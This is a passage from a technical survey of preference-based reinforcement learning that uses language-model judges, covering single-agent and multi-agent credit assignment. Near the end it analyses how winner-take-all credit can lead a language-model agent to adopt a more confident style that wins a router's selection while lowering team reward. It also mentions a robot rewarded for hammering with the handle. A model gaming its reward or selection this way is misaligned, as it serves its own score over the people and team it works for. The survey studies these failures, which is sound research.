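PRIMT combines the two judges' answers using probabilistic soft logic, a system of rules in which a statement's truth can take any value from 0 to 1. If the judges agree and at least one is confident, PRIMT keeps their answer. If they disagree, it weighs each judge's answer by the judge's confidence and by how well the pair of trajectories suits that judge's kind of evidence. Vision gets more weight when the key frames look different, and language gets more weight when one trajectory is much jerkier than the other. If neither judge is confident, the pair counts as undecided and adds nothing to the reward model's loss.

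When the language model and the vision-language model disagree, PRIMT calculates the support for each model's answer. It adds the model's confidence to a difference score, then subtracts 1, and treats a negative result as zero. The score measures how much the movements differ for the language model, and how much the frames differ for the vision-language model. Suppose the language model prefers A with confidence 0.85 and the movements differ by 0.55. The support for A is then 0.40. If the vision-language model prefers B with confidence 0.75 and the frames differ by 0.80, the support for B is 0.55. PRIMT then divides a total weight of 1 between A, B and "undecided", keeping as close as possible to the rules. B gets at least 0.55 and wins, even though the language model was more confident.

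Wang and colleagues checked the reasoning behind these rules on 200 pairs that human experts had labelled from a button-pressing task. Vision labels generally became more accurate as the visual difference grew, and language labels generally became more accurate as the difference in movement grew.

By the same arithmetic, the rule for abstaining has an effect only if the two confidences add up to less than 1. Even a bare 3–2 majority with a stated confidence of 0.6 scores 0.6, and two such scores add up to 1.2. Most abstentions therefore probably come from judges answering "undecided" themselves.

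Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of PRIMT's labels by comparing them with those of a script that had access to the true reward. They published the results as bar charts, without percentages. PRIMT produced more correct labels and fewer undecided ones than RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses only a vision-language model. It also produced more correct labels than versions of itself without the repeated votes or without the logic rules.

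The effect on the robot's performance was similar. In two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object, removing either the votes or the rules clearly lowered the success rate over five runs. Replacing the rules with the simpler policy of trusting the more confident judge caused the larger drop. Giving the text and images together to one model also worked poorly. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, PRIMT's performance fell, but by less than that of the best competing method.

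PRIMT even beat a learner trained on the script's perfect labels in two of the eight simulated tasks. But PRIMT also trained on trajectories generated by a language model, which the other learner did not, so the result doesn't show that PRIMT's labels were better. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 comparisons per run, which would take up to 200,000 queries at five votes from each of the two judges.

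### Using the split in the votes

Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, keeps the split between votes instead of reducing it to one winning answer. The first experiments had a single agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal, sometimes through locked doors. The judge compares two consecutive states and picks the one closer to completing the task. Lin measured how often four language models ranked 1,000 such pairs correctly:

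| Locked doors | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 76% | 93% | 100% |
| One | 54% | 65% | 89% | 98% |
| Two | 58% | 60% | 90% | 99% |

Current models would probably do better on such small puzzles, but the weaker models are still useful for showing what happens to a learner whose judge is often wrong.

Lin fits a score for each state using the Bradley–Terry formula. For a single pair of states, if a fraction c of the votes prefers one to the other, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(c / (1 − c)). Four votes out of five give a gap of 1.39, three out of five give 0.41, and an even split gives 0. The agent's reward for a step is the new state's score minus the old state's. When the judge's votes split evenly, the agent gets no reward, which does less damage than a misleading reward.

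To test how much repeated queries help, Lin randomly flipped some correct labels. With 60% label accuracy, the average return in the two-door task was close to zero with one query per pair and almost optimal with ten. The labels themselves improve less than the return does. With ten independent votes, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right for 63% of pairs, tied for 20% and wrong for 17%. Ties produce no reward, and the reward model averages over many neighbouring states, which may explain the rest of the improvement.

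Averaging over repeated queries cancels random flips, but a real language model may misread a situation the same way every time. Lin found that five queries helped Mixtral in all four single-agent tasks tried, so at least some of its errors must have varied between queries. However, Lin's proof covers only inconsistent answers, and a mistake the judge repeats every time produces a large reward that indicates high confidence.

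Asking again won't fix a judge that has misunderstood the goal, which seems to have happened in one of Lin's robot tasks. A one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward without falling, so the prompt asked judges to compare its speed in two consecutive states. The weaker models' labels rewarded the robot for going faster, whether or not that helped it stay upright.

### What changes with several agents

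The first complication is that adding robots makes the input longer. In PRIMT's door-opening task, a trajectory has 100 steps with 15 numbers each, so a comparison of two trajectories covers 3,000 numbers. Ten robots would bring that to about 30,000. The method for selecting key frames would also need to change. PRIMT detects a pause from the combined change in all the measurements and actions. In a group, one robot may stop to hand over a part while nine others keep moving, so the combined change stays large and PRIMT would miss the pause. Running PRIMT's key-frame filters separately for each robot would catch it, but could produce 200 images per trajectory.

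*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces IMAP, a method that gives the judge only a summary of how each episode ended. IMAP trained teams of five or ten units to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. The judge, a small language model called Qwen-4B, received the remaining health of every unit, the deaths on each side and the length of the battle. The prompt told it to prefer battles that preserved the team's health and damaged the enemy, and to prefer shorter battles when the results were similar. It could answer 0 if the choice was too difficult.

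The sample prompt shows what such a judge can add. In one battle, two of the team's five marines survive and one enemy is left with 4% of its health. In the other, all five marines die and two enemies survive. Neither battle is a win, so a rule based only on wins can't rank them, even though the team came much closer to winning the first.

In the battles between teams of five, the win rates depended heavily on the judge:

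| Team | Win/loss rule | Gemma3-270M | Gemma3-4B | Qwen-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 44.0% | 31.0% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| Terran | 46.8% | 32.7% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| Zerg | 42.1% | 27.8% | 42.7% | 43.8% |

Labels from the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, led to a win rate 13 to 14 percentage points lower than labels from a rule that checks who won, so a bad foundation model judge can be worse than using no foundation model. Across all nine scenarios, which include larger teams, Qwen-4B's labels led to an average win rate of 35.9%, against 32.5% for the rule. The gain is modest, and in several scenarios it is smaller than the variation between the five runs. A conventional reward model combined with a standard learning algorithm averaged 22.3%, so IMAP's way of learning from labels contributed more than its choice of judge.

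A summary of the final state also can't show which agent did what. If a unit draws the enemy away from its teammates and dies, the summary shows only one more dead ally. The method didn't use a language model for its other benchmark, in which several agents control different joints of one simulated body, because joint angles and speeds are hard to describe meaningfully.

*DPM* has language models compare the agents' contributions as well as whole trajectories. In an earlier version of the StarCraft benchmark, it substantially outperformed the baselines when rewards were sparse. Comparing contributions requires separate data for each unit, because the units' combined health does not show which of them helped.

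Even a detailed record may not match what the agents could observe. A judge that sees the whole map might mark a robot down for entering a corridor blocked just beyond the robot's view, even though entering was sensible. A judge given only the robot's own observations can recognise that the decision was sensible, but may be unable to tell whether the team benefited. With the full view, some of the unfair labels average out, because the reward model is trained on many corridors and can learn how often such a choice works. But these labels still add noise that was absent from PRIMT's tests, which used a single robot and a complete record of its measurements.

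### Asking about one agent at a time

In later experiments, Lin asked the judge for a separate label for each agent. The description marks one agent as "ego" and the others as "teammate", and the judge decides whether the ego agent's action helped the team. The judge then repeats this with the next agent as ego, so one agent can get a favourable label and another an unfavourable one in the same step. With one label for the whole team, a good move and a bad move might cancel out, and neither agent would learn from the step.

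Agents with the same job can share a reward model, because swapping the "ego" and "teammate" marks turns one agent's situation into the other's. Agents with different jobs each need their own model. Lin needed 4,400 pairs of states in total for two agents with the same job, and 1,000 pairs for a group of five.

The judgments depended heavily on the prompts. In the Two-Switch task, two agents must press separate switches to open a door. Lin told the judge to assume that the teammate would take the best action for the team. Otherwise, each agent might keep reacting to the other's changing plans, or one might leave all the work to its partner.

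Assuming an ideal partner changes what a contribution preference means. MAGPIE's idealised judges evaluate an agent against what its partner actually does. In the coordination game where a pair gets 10 if both choose A and 6 if both choose B, these judges can leave the pair stuck on B. A judge that assumes an ideal partner would favour A for both agents, which would get them 10. The assumption doesn't help when two plans are equally good. If the agents need to take different switches and either agent could take either one, separate judgments might send both to the same switch.

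In another task, one agent heals victims and the other clears rubble that blocks the way to them. The prompt listed which piece of rubble blocked which room and stated that the healer depends on the clearer. It therefore already contained much of the cause and effect, and the judge only had to apply it to the current positions.

Lin compared labels from three language models and a hand-written ranking rule, with three runs of each. The third task was Pistonball, in which five pistons move up and down to push a ball to the left. The results, reported mostly as learning curves, varied by task:

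- In Two-Switch, GPT-4o's labels led to the best possible return within 250,000 steps. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B learned more slowly but also got there with two queries per pair. Labels from Llama 3.1 8B failed with one query.
- In the rescue task, all three models' labels led to the best possible return. GPT-4o's labels worked slightly better than the hand-written rule, which always sent the clearer to the blocking rubble first, even when it was passing another piece.
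- In Pistonball, both Llama models did better than GPT-4o, which had some trouble with the physics.

The models rank differently in each task, so a judge's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will judge a particular group. All the learners that relied on the sparse team reward did worse within the same number of steps. Two of them, QMIX and the value decomposition network, learned much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, so the comparison mainly measures learning speed. They also lacked the knowledge that Lin had put into the prompts.

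Lin reports an episode of the rescue task in which the healer's reward dropped at two steps where its teammate made important progress and the healer did nothing special. Lin sees this as useful pressure against lazy agents, but the drop is a doubtful measure of the healer's contribution, because a healer whose path is blocked may have nothing better to do than wait. If the same model judges every agent, this scoring pattern affects the whole group at once.

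### Labels for a trade-off

Many groups have several conflicting goals, so judging their behaviour depends on how much of one goal to give up for another. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) described this trade-off in ordinary words in the prompt to their judge, GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap language model. They trained one agent to control the lights at a single simulated junction, so the study doesn't cover coordination between junctions.

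A template turned each traffic scene into text giving the current light phase, the density of cars and the queue in each lane, the number of vehicles that had passed and the carbon emitted. The judge assessed each scene on every objective separately, then on the overall goal of reducing emissions while losing little or no throughput. Its output was 1, 2 or 0, where 0 meant "not sure or no difference".

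The resulting controller did better than controllers trained on throughput or emissions alone. Its throughput was close to that of a controller with a hand-weighted reward, but it emitted about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, compared with about 60 for the hand-weighted one. Zhao and colleagues had tried nine combinations of weights for the hand-weighted reward, and using the language model made that search unnecessary.

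The reported cost of about 20,000 labels is 10 to 20 cents, for one to two million tokens. That is 50 to 100 tokens per label, fewer than in the paper's own example of a single scene, so the real figure was probably higher. Even ten times the reported cost would be only a dollar or two.

The judge answered 0 for 44% of the pairs, and Zhao and colleagues discarded them. This removes noise, but it may also remove the most useful information. If one scene has higher throughput and lower emissions than another, it is better however the two are weighted, so the label doesn't show how the judge trades one off against the other. Only pairs in which one scene wins on throughput and the other on emissions can show that, and an unsure judge is most likely to abstain on those pairs. The algorithm also chose pairs on which its three reward models disagreed, which may have raised the share of difficult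 ones. A count of abstentions by type of pair would show whether the judge abstained more often on pairs that involve a trade-off.

The wording of the goal did have a clear effect on the trade-off. In a second experiment, traffic was equally heavy in both directions, and only this wording changed. With a prompt for balance, throughput was almost equal. A prompt to prioritise the north–south direction because of buses raised that direction's share to 58%, and a prompt for high north–south throughput because of possible emergency vehicles raised it to 77%. But nobody could have predicted the 58% share from the word "prioritise", so a designer who needs a particular balance still has to train a controller, measure the result and adjust the prompt.

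With many junctions, the same label could do harm. A junction that lets cars through quickly may jam the next one, and a judge given only the first junction's record would still reward the first.

### Labels compared with scores and reward code

A foundation model can score each trajectory separately instead of comparing two. Some methods give a score at every step, for example by measuring how closely an image matches a written description of the goal. Scores can show that both trajectories were bad, which a preference label can't. But scores have to mean the same thing across thousands of separate queries, while a comparison only needs the right order within one query. If a judge gives a 6 in one query and a 7 in another, the difference may come from the behaviour or from a change in the judge's standard. Wang and colleagues describe direct rewards from foundation models as often noisy,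 and prefer labels for this reason.

A model can also write the reward function as computer code. The code gives the same answer every time, runs without further calls to the model, and can be read by people. But it measures only what the model included, and an error in it affects every step of training.

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) combines reward code with preference labels from a vision-language model, for one robot at a time. In one task, the robot has to hammer in a nail. If the system chooses among versions of the code by task success, it may pick one that puts nearly all the weight on the nail, and the robot can then drive the nail in with the hammer's handle. *CoRe* instead picks the version that agrees with the most labels. A language model writes four versions in each of five rounds, and checking them against stored labels is much faster than training a robot on each.

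The labels also train a separate reward model, which covers aspects of the task that are hard to code. Pairs that the judge calls "incomparable" are excluded. On three of the ten simulated tasks, including the hammer task, the combination learned faster than the human reference and matched or exceeded its final performance.

For a group, reward code could assign a separate reward to each agent. Lin mentions an existing method in which a language model writes and gradually refines such functions, and warns that its errors can mislead the agents. Checking the code against labels would catch some of these errors, but only if the labels are about individual agents. For example, one function might give the first of two agents nine-tenths of every team reward, while another gives it one-tenth. The rewards add up to the same total either way, so both functions agree with exactly the same team labels,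 and no number of team labels could show which division is right.

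## Learning each agent's reward from one judgment of the team

A team label shows which joint trajectory was better, but each agent's learning algorithm needs to know whether that agent's own actions helped.

Suppose two robots carry a table, and in every recorded trajectory they either both walk slowly or both walk fast. The judge prefers the fast trajectories, and the fitted reward model gives them a team total 2 points higher. The model could split those 2 points between the robots as (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) or (3, −1). Each split adds up to 2, so each gives the judge's choice the same probability, 88%, and the same loss. The judge's preferences therefore don't determine each robot's share.

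The robots would learn different behavior from these splits. Under (1, 1), both learn to walk fast. Under (2, 0), the second robot gets the same reward at either speed. Under (3, −1), it learns to walk slowly while its partner walks fast, which never happened in the recordings and might tip the table over. More labels on the same kind of pair wouldn't help distinguish these splits, but a label on a pair in which only one robot changed speed would, provided that the team's reward is the sum of two separate effects.

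Some ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a theoretical paper about a single agent, points out that preferences reveal rewards only through differences in return. Adding 5 to the return of every trajectory changes neither the labels nor the best policy. Likewise, moving a constant from one robot's reward to the other's doesn't change how either robot ranks its own actions. But the split of the 2 points matters because it can reverse that ranking.

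Training will still produce some split. If the model adds the two shares with equal weight and both start at zero, every label moves them by the same amount and they end at (1, 1). This split happens to be sensible here, but it comes from the model's design, not from anything the judge observed.

### Values that let agents act separately

The usual way to get individual signals from a team reward is value decomposition, in which the agents' separate value functions together serve a common goal, as *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) puts it. A value differs from a reward in that it also counts the rewards expected later. Write qᵢ for agent i's value, which depends only on what that agent observes and does, and Q for the value of the joint action. The value decomposition network (VDN) adds the individual values up:

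Q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that can depend on the state but must never decrease when an individual value rises. This is called a monotonic decomposition. In MAGPIE, Mu and colleagues instead start with the individual agents, learning a reward for each from separate labels and then adding the rewards together.

Both forms satisfy a consistency condition, often called Individual-Global-Max: if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the result is the joint action with the highest team value. For example, suppose the first agent values left at 3 and right at 1, and the second values left at 0 and right at 2. Their separate choices are left and right, for a total of 5. Changing either choice lowers the total to 3, and changing both lowers it to 1. The agents therefore don't need to communicate when they act. The condition also saves computation,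 because five agents with 11 actions each have 161,051 joint actions but only 55 individual values to compare.

The drawback is that some tasks don't fit. If a door opens only when two agents press their switches together, the joint value is 1 when both press and 0 otherwise. No sum of individual values can reproduce this, because any such sum gives the two matched outcomes (both press or neither does) the same total as the two mixed ones, and here the totals are 1 and 0. The coordination game from earlier doesn't fit a sum for the same reason. QMIX can represent the door, for instance by taking the smaller of the two individual values, but it can't represent the coordination game. In that game, A is better than B if the partner chooses A and worse if the partner chooses B, but an agent's individual value for A is one number that can't depend on the partner's choice.

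### O-MAPL, step by step

VDN and QMIX assume that the team's reward is available. *O-MAPL*, by Bui, Mai and Nguyen, puts the value decomposition inside the preference loss, so it learns each agent's values offline and directly from team labels.

It starts from a link between rewards and values. The value of a joint action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the next state, so subtraction recovers the reward:

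r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

If a joint action is worth 10, the next state is worth 8 on average and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the reward must be 10 − 7.92 = 2.08. *O-MAPL* uses "soft" values, which include a penalty for straying from the behaviour in the dataset. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. V is then a kind of average of Q over the joint actions in the data that leans towards the better ones:

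V(s) = β log Σ μ(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / β)

Here μ is the probability of each joint action in the dataset. With μ and β fixed, reward functions and Q-functions correspond one to one. The method can therefore replace each step's reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with Q(s, a) − γV(s′) and fit Q to the labels without training a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation similarly rewrites the reward in terms of the policy it trains.

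The method decomposes the team's Q and V by agent, using a mixing network that combines each agent's qᵢ and vᵢ in weighted sums with non-negative weights. Fitting the labels adjusts the individual values and the weights together. If the labels never conflict, widening the reward gap between two trajectories always makes the labels slightly more probable, so the rewards could grow without limit. The method therefore penalises large rewards by adding the term x − x²/2 for each step's reward x.

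Calculating V exactly would mean summing over all joint actions, and 20 units with 26 actions each have about 2 × 10²⁸ of them. Instead, training adjusts V to minimise the average, over joint actions in the dataset, of

exp((Q − V) / β) − (Q − V) / β − 1

This average is lowest exactly when V has the value in the formula above, and estimating the average requires only joint actions in the dataset.

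#### What the convexity proof covers

Bui and colleagues prove that with a weighted sum as the mixing function, the objective for fitting the labels is concave in the individual values and concave in the weights. An algorithm that keeps climbing a concave objective won't get stuck below the maximum. The loss for V is convex, which gives the same guarantee for minimisation. Neither the concavity nor the convexity holds with a two-layer mixing network. Earlier work by some of the same researchers also found that two-layer networks overfit small offline datasets.

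The proof treats the values and the weights one at a time. Together they form products, which aren't linear when both factors vary. For example, a weight of 1 with a value of 2 and a weight of 2 with a value of 1 both give 2, but the point halfway between them gives 2.25. In the implementation, neural networks compute the values and the weights, and the objective need not be concave in the networks' parameters.

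A concave objective can have a flat top, so concavity doesn't ensure the "unique convergence" that *O-MAPL* says it guarantees in theory. In the table-carrying example, (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all lie on the flat top. The penalty on large rewards doesn't distinguish between them, because it applies to the team's reward and not to the shares.

#### From team values to separate policies

O-MAPL's last step largely avoids this problem by having each agent imitate its own actions in the dataset instead of picking the action with its highest qᵢ. Each agent copies a step more strongly if the joint action was good. The weight on each step is exp((Q − V) / β), using the team's Q and V. With β at 1, a joint action worth 1 more than the state's value gets a weight of 2.72, and one worth 1 less gets 0.37.

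Suppose half the table-carrying data is slow, with a team value of 0, and half is fast, with a team value of 2. Each robot then learns to walk fast 88% of the time. This holds even if the robots' individual values for walking fast are 3 and −1, because the weight depends only on their sum. But all agents get the same weight for the same step, so an agent that did nothing useful during a good joint action is imitated as strongly as the one that did the work. The only correction comes from averaging, which works only if the dataset also shows the idle behaviour alongside worse teammates.

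Bui and colleagues prove that the separately trained policies, taken together, are also the best solution to the team's imitation problem among all joint policies in which agents choose independently. They call this global-local consistency. The proof is short because the logarithm of a product of probabilities is a sum, so each agent can maximise its own term.

This guarantee is weaker than its name suggests, since the imitation problem rewards resemblance to good data rather than the return itself. The two robots choose their speeds randomly and independently, so they walk at different speeds 21% of the time. Halving β lowers that to 3.5%. But if slow and fast are equally good and equally common, each robot chooses each speed half the time, and they mismatch on half of all attempts whatever β is. They would do better if both always walked fast or both always walked slowly.

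### How O-MAPL performed, and who labelled the data

The main tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. They covered 19 scenarios, with 2,000 pairs of trajectories per scenario and four training runs per method. No dataset of human preferences existed for multi-agent tasks, so Bui and colleagues made two sets of labels. One set came from a rule that preferred the trajectory of the better-trained team. The other came from GPT-4o, which compared the same kind of end-of-battle summaries that IMAP's judge received. Labelling all 38,000 pairs with GPT-4o cost $42.53, or about a tenth of a cent per label.

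These are the win rates averaged over the 19 scenarios:

| Method | Rule-based labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred trajectories | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Each agent learning from the labels alone | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Reward model first, then an offline algorithm | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Same as O-MAPL, but adding values with equal weights | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |

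Agents that learned independently from the team's label did worse than agents that copied the preferred team. Adding the agents' values together, the simplest form of decomposition, raised the win rate by about 9 points, and learning the weights added less than 3 more. Results for individual scenarios vary too much to support finer conclusions, with standard deviations often above 20 points.

For O-MAPL, GPT-4o's labels led to a higher win rate than the rule's in 18 of the 19 scenarios, though the rule was a weak baseline. It used only which team had produced a trajectory, so it would rank a strong team's defeat above a weak team's win. GPT-4o was given information about how each battle ended, along with the same standard as in IMAP's prompt, based on health and the length of the battle. A short script could probably have applied that standard to the same numbers, but the experiment didn't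 include one.

The learned rewards fit this explanation. In a scenario with two allied units against 64 enemies, training on GPT-4o's labels gave preferred trajectories an average learned return of 14.1 and rejected ones −12.9. With the rule's labels, the averages were 9.3 and −8.4. A Bradley–Terry model learns larger gaps from more consistent labels, and labels based on the outcome are likely to agree better with what the trajectories contain.

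The second benchmark, MAMuJoCo, divides the joints of a simulated body among several agents. Its 1,000 pairs per task have only rule-based labels. O-MAPL achieved a return of 1,114 on the one-legged Hopper, 25% above the next best method. Its leads on Ant (1,406 against 1,376) and HalfCheetah (4,382 against 4,288) were smaller than the variation between runs.

IMAP, the online method from *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also decomposes values. It derives advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the usual one. The central critic uses a team advantage, and each agent's policy uses a separate one.

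### Good play on the losing side

Team labels are most misleading when good and bad agents play on the same team. *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five StarCraft units. In the preferred trajectory, the first, third and fourth units follow medium-quality policies, and the second and fifth follow poor ones. In the rejected trajectory, the two groups are swapped. If every unit imitates the preferred trajectory, the second and fifth learn from the worse of their two examples.

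Kou and colleagues' method, AMADPO, first uses a script to label 500 trajectory pairs per dataset. The script gives each pair a team label and an additional label for each agent, which compares that agent's behaviour in the two trajectories. Five agents therefore need six labels per pair. *DPM* instead ranks the agents against each other at every step, which by Kou and colleagues' count takes 400 labels for five agents and two 20-step segments.

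A model trained on these labels then predicts team preferences for 3,000 unlabelled pairs and scores each agent within each trajectory. The scores become weights that add up to 1. For example, two agents with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12 at the usual temperature of 1. The policies train on the pairs without a reward model. The loss makes actions in the preferred trajectory more probable and those in the rejected one less probable, in proportion to each agent's weight.

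AMADPO reverses the weights in the rejected trajectory. Otherwise, the best agent there would have the largest weight, and the loss would push its policy away from good behaviour hardest. With the weights reversed, the agent with a score of 2 gets 0.12 and the agent with a score of 0 gets 0.88, so the loss mainly pushes the policy of the agent that played badly.

Kou and colleagues describe this as learning from good agents in both trajectories. In their formula, though, the weights in the rejected trajectory are small but never negative, so the loss still makes the good agent's actions there slightly less probable. An agent can learn those actions only if they also appear in preferred trajectories.

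The tests covered 12 SMAC maps with two datasets each, and AMADPO had the highest average return on 15 of the 24 datasets. It also beat ICQ, an offline algorithm that trained on the true team reward, on 19 datasets. AMADPO's extra labels help explain this, because they show which agents played well and the team reward doesn't. The script based those labels on the quality of the policy controlling each agent, which a person or a language model watching the battle would have to guess. Kou and colleagues also deliberately mixed strong and weak agents to create the problem the method addresses.

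On two maps, reversing the weights raised the return in all four datasets, for example from 6.82 to 9.46. But the four averages for the unreversed version also appear in a test of a different design choice, so at least one of the two comparisons probably contains a copying error. The argument for reversing the weights is sound without these results, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Reward models that weight agents and moments

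An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model counts every step equally, although a judge may have chosen a segment because of one moment in it. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which was tested with a single agent and human labels, learns how much each step should count. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. One layer gives each step a reward that depends on what happened before it, and another uses the whole segment to give each step a weight. The segment's score is the weighted sum of the rewards, so two steps with rewards of 4 and 1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 score 3.7, whereas equal weights of 0.5 would give 2.5. *Preference Transformer* solved several control tasks on which earlier reward models had failed, and it gave more weight to the critical events.

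Zhu and colleagues extended this to teams with a multi-agent preference transformer, MAPT, which learns from team labels alone. It uses a chain of transformers to model how the agents' actions depend on each other and how each step depends on earlier ones. One agent's action can then count for more or less in the team's score at each step depending on what its teammates did, so the score is no longer a plain average over the agents.

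More flexible weights can't supply information that the comparisons lack. If the two robots always change speed together, a weight of 1 on the first robot and 0 on the second fits the comparisons as well as the reverse. A transformer can, however, apply patterns learned from other comparisons in which the agents behaved differently.

Zhu and colleagues report that MAPT's learned reward closely resembles the expert-designed one, but Kou and colleagues found that its predictions failed to match the true reward on one of their mixed-quality StarCraft datasets. Both can be right, since a team of uneven agents is a much harder case. ICQ did better with MAPT's rewards than with the true ones on only five of Kou and colleagues' 24 datasets. On one of the hardest maps, ICQ's return fell from 10.4 with the true rewards to 0.63 with MAPT's, even though they had trained MAPT on the individual labels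 too.

MAPT was more useful for ranking agents. On two difficult maps, simpler networks gave many of the poor agents above-average weights. Both transformers mostly ranked the medium agents higher, though MAPT did so more clearly, and AMADPO learned best with MAPT's weights. AMADPO needs only a rough ordering of the agents in a trajectory, while ICQ needs accurate rewards at every step, so a model can rank agents well enough for AMADPO even if its rewards for each step are badly wrong.

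### Teams of language models, and agents with different goals

Value decomposition works when a network can list and score the possible actions. A language model's action is a whole written response, and in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) say that the number of possible responses typically makes value-based methods ineffective. One of their methods fits a reward model to team labels and does not divide the reward among the agents. The agents produce several joint solutions to the same task, and each agent's update uses the team's score for a solution minus the average score across the solutions. If three solutions score 5, 3 and 1, every agent's responses get +2, 0 and −2 respectively. An agent that wrote something useless in the best solution still gets +2, and only repeated sampling with different teammates' responses can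 correct that.

All of these methods assume that the agents share one goal, including AMADPO, whose individual labels measure how well an agent plays for the team. AMADPO also assumes that good play stays good when the teammates change. This assumption fails in the coordination game, where choosing B is right with one partner and wrong with another.

The assumption is false in the prisoner's dilemma. The game's total payoffs of 6, 4, 4 and 2 decompose exactly into a base of 2 plus 2 for each agent that cooperates, and value decomposition would learn this from well-chosen team comparisons. But the 2 points added per cooperator are the agent's contribution to the total, not its own gain, so the learned values are useful only to a designer who controls both agents and wants the highest total. Bui and colleagues accept this limit for O-MAPL and say that settings mixing cooperation with competition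 would need different methods.

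## Measuring what each agent contributed

Value decomposition infers each agent's share from whatever combinations of behaviour the data contain. The alternative is to replace one agent's behaviour, keep the others' unchanged, and compare the team's results. The estimated contribution depends heavily on the replacement behaviour.

### Defaults, averages and orders of arrival

A difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a fixed default action, such as standing still. In the earlier example, where an agent walks away from a resource just as its partner picks up another, the agent receives a difference reward of 0 for walking away, because its partner would have scored even if the first agent had stood still.

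A counterfactual baseline replaces the fixed default with the agent's own average behaviour. COMA, a method from 2018, calculates this average with a central critic Q:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) · Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)

The sum runs over all the actions agent i could have taken, while the others' actions stay the same. At the door with two switches, for example, if the partner presses its switch and agent i has a 75% chance of pressing its own, the average value is 0.75. Pressing therefore scores 0.25, and not pressing scores −0.75.

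The Shapley value also varies which teammates are present. It adds the agents to the team one at a time and averages what an agent adds over every possible order. With v(S) for the result that a group S achieves and n for the number of agents,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group S that excludes agent i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

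For example, a team might have two solvers and a checker, and succeed if the checker and at least one solver are present. The agents can join in six possible orders. The checker completes a working team in four of them and each solver in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for the checker and 1/6 for each solver. Removing one agent at a time from the full team gives 1 for the checker and 0 for each solver, because either solver can cover for the other. The Shapley value also reflects that the team would fail if both solvers left, but calculating it may need a separate test for each group of agents, and nine agents already form 512 groups.

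### Paying the agent that the router selects

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies teams of language models in which a router picks one agent's answer and only that answer earns a reward. In the paper's example, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

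Under shared reward, both agents receive the picked answer's reward, while under winner-take-all, only the agent that wrote the answer does. Agent 1's contribution is the expected reward with both agents present minus the reward if agent 2 always answered. This equals 0.8 × (R₁ − R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for agent 1's and agent 2's answers. The last column shows what agent 2 loses because the router usually picks agent 1.

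| Who is correct | Shared reward, on average | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward displaced from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns always add up to agent 1's reward under winner-take-all. When both answers are correct, the team would do just as well without agent 1, but agent 1 still receives 0.8 for being selected.

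Winner-take-all credit gives agents an incentive to raise their chance of selection, even at the team's expense. Suppose the router picks agent 1 80% of the time and agent 2 the other 20%, and that agent 1 is right 60% of the time and agent 2 is right 90% of the time, regardless of which is picked. The team's expected reward is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. If agent 1 learns a more confident style that raises its chance of selection to 0.9 without making it more accurate, winner-take-all reinforces that style because agent 1's own expected reward rises from 0.48 to 0.54, even though the team's falls to 0.63.

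Ben-Gal and Tong prove the general version. Let J be the team's expected reward and Uᵢ the part of it that arrives while the router is picking agent i, so that J is the sum of all the Uᵢ. Winner-take-all changes agent i's parameters in the direction that raises Uᵢ. The error in that direction, compared with the one that raises J, is

∇ᵢUᵢ − ∇ᵢJ = −∇ᵢ Σ Uⱼ, summed over all the other agents j

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's parameters. The error disappears if the router ignores the answers, for instance by picking at random, since no agent can then take selections from another.

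In eight small simulated systems whose gradients could be calculated exactly, winner-take-all always ended below shared reward. On average it achieved 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 99% for shared reward. With real language models, the bias was too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

### What a contribution can improve

The router example gives agent 1 a different contribution in each row, and one might hope to summarise an agent's worth in a single number. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this works only if the agents don't interact. Numbers that add up to the right value for every possible group exist exactly when

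v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)

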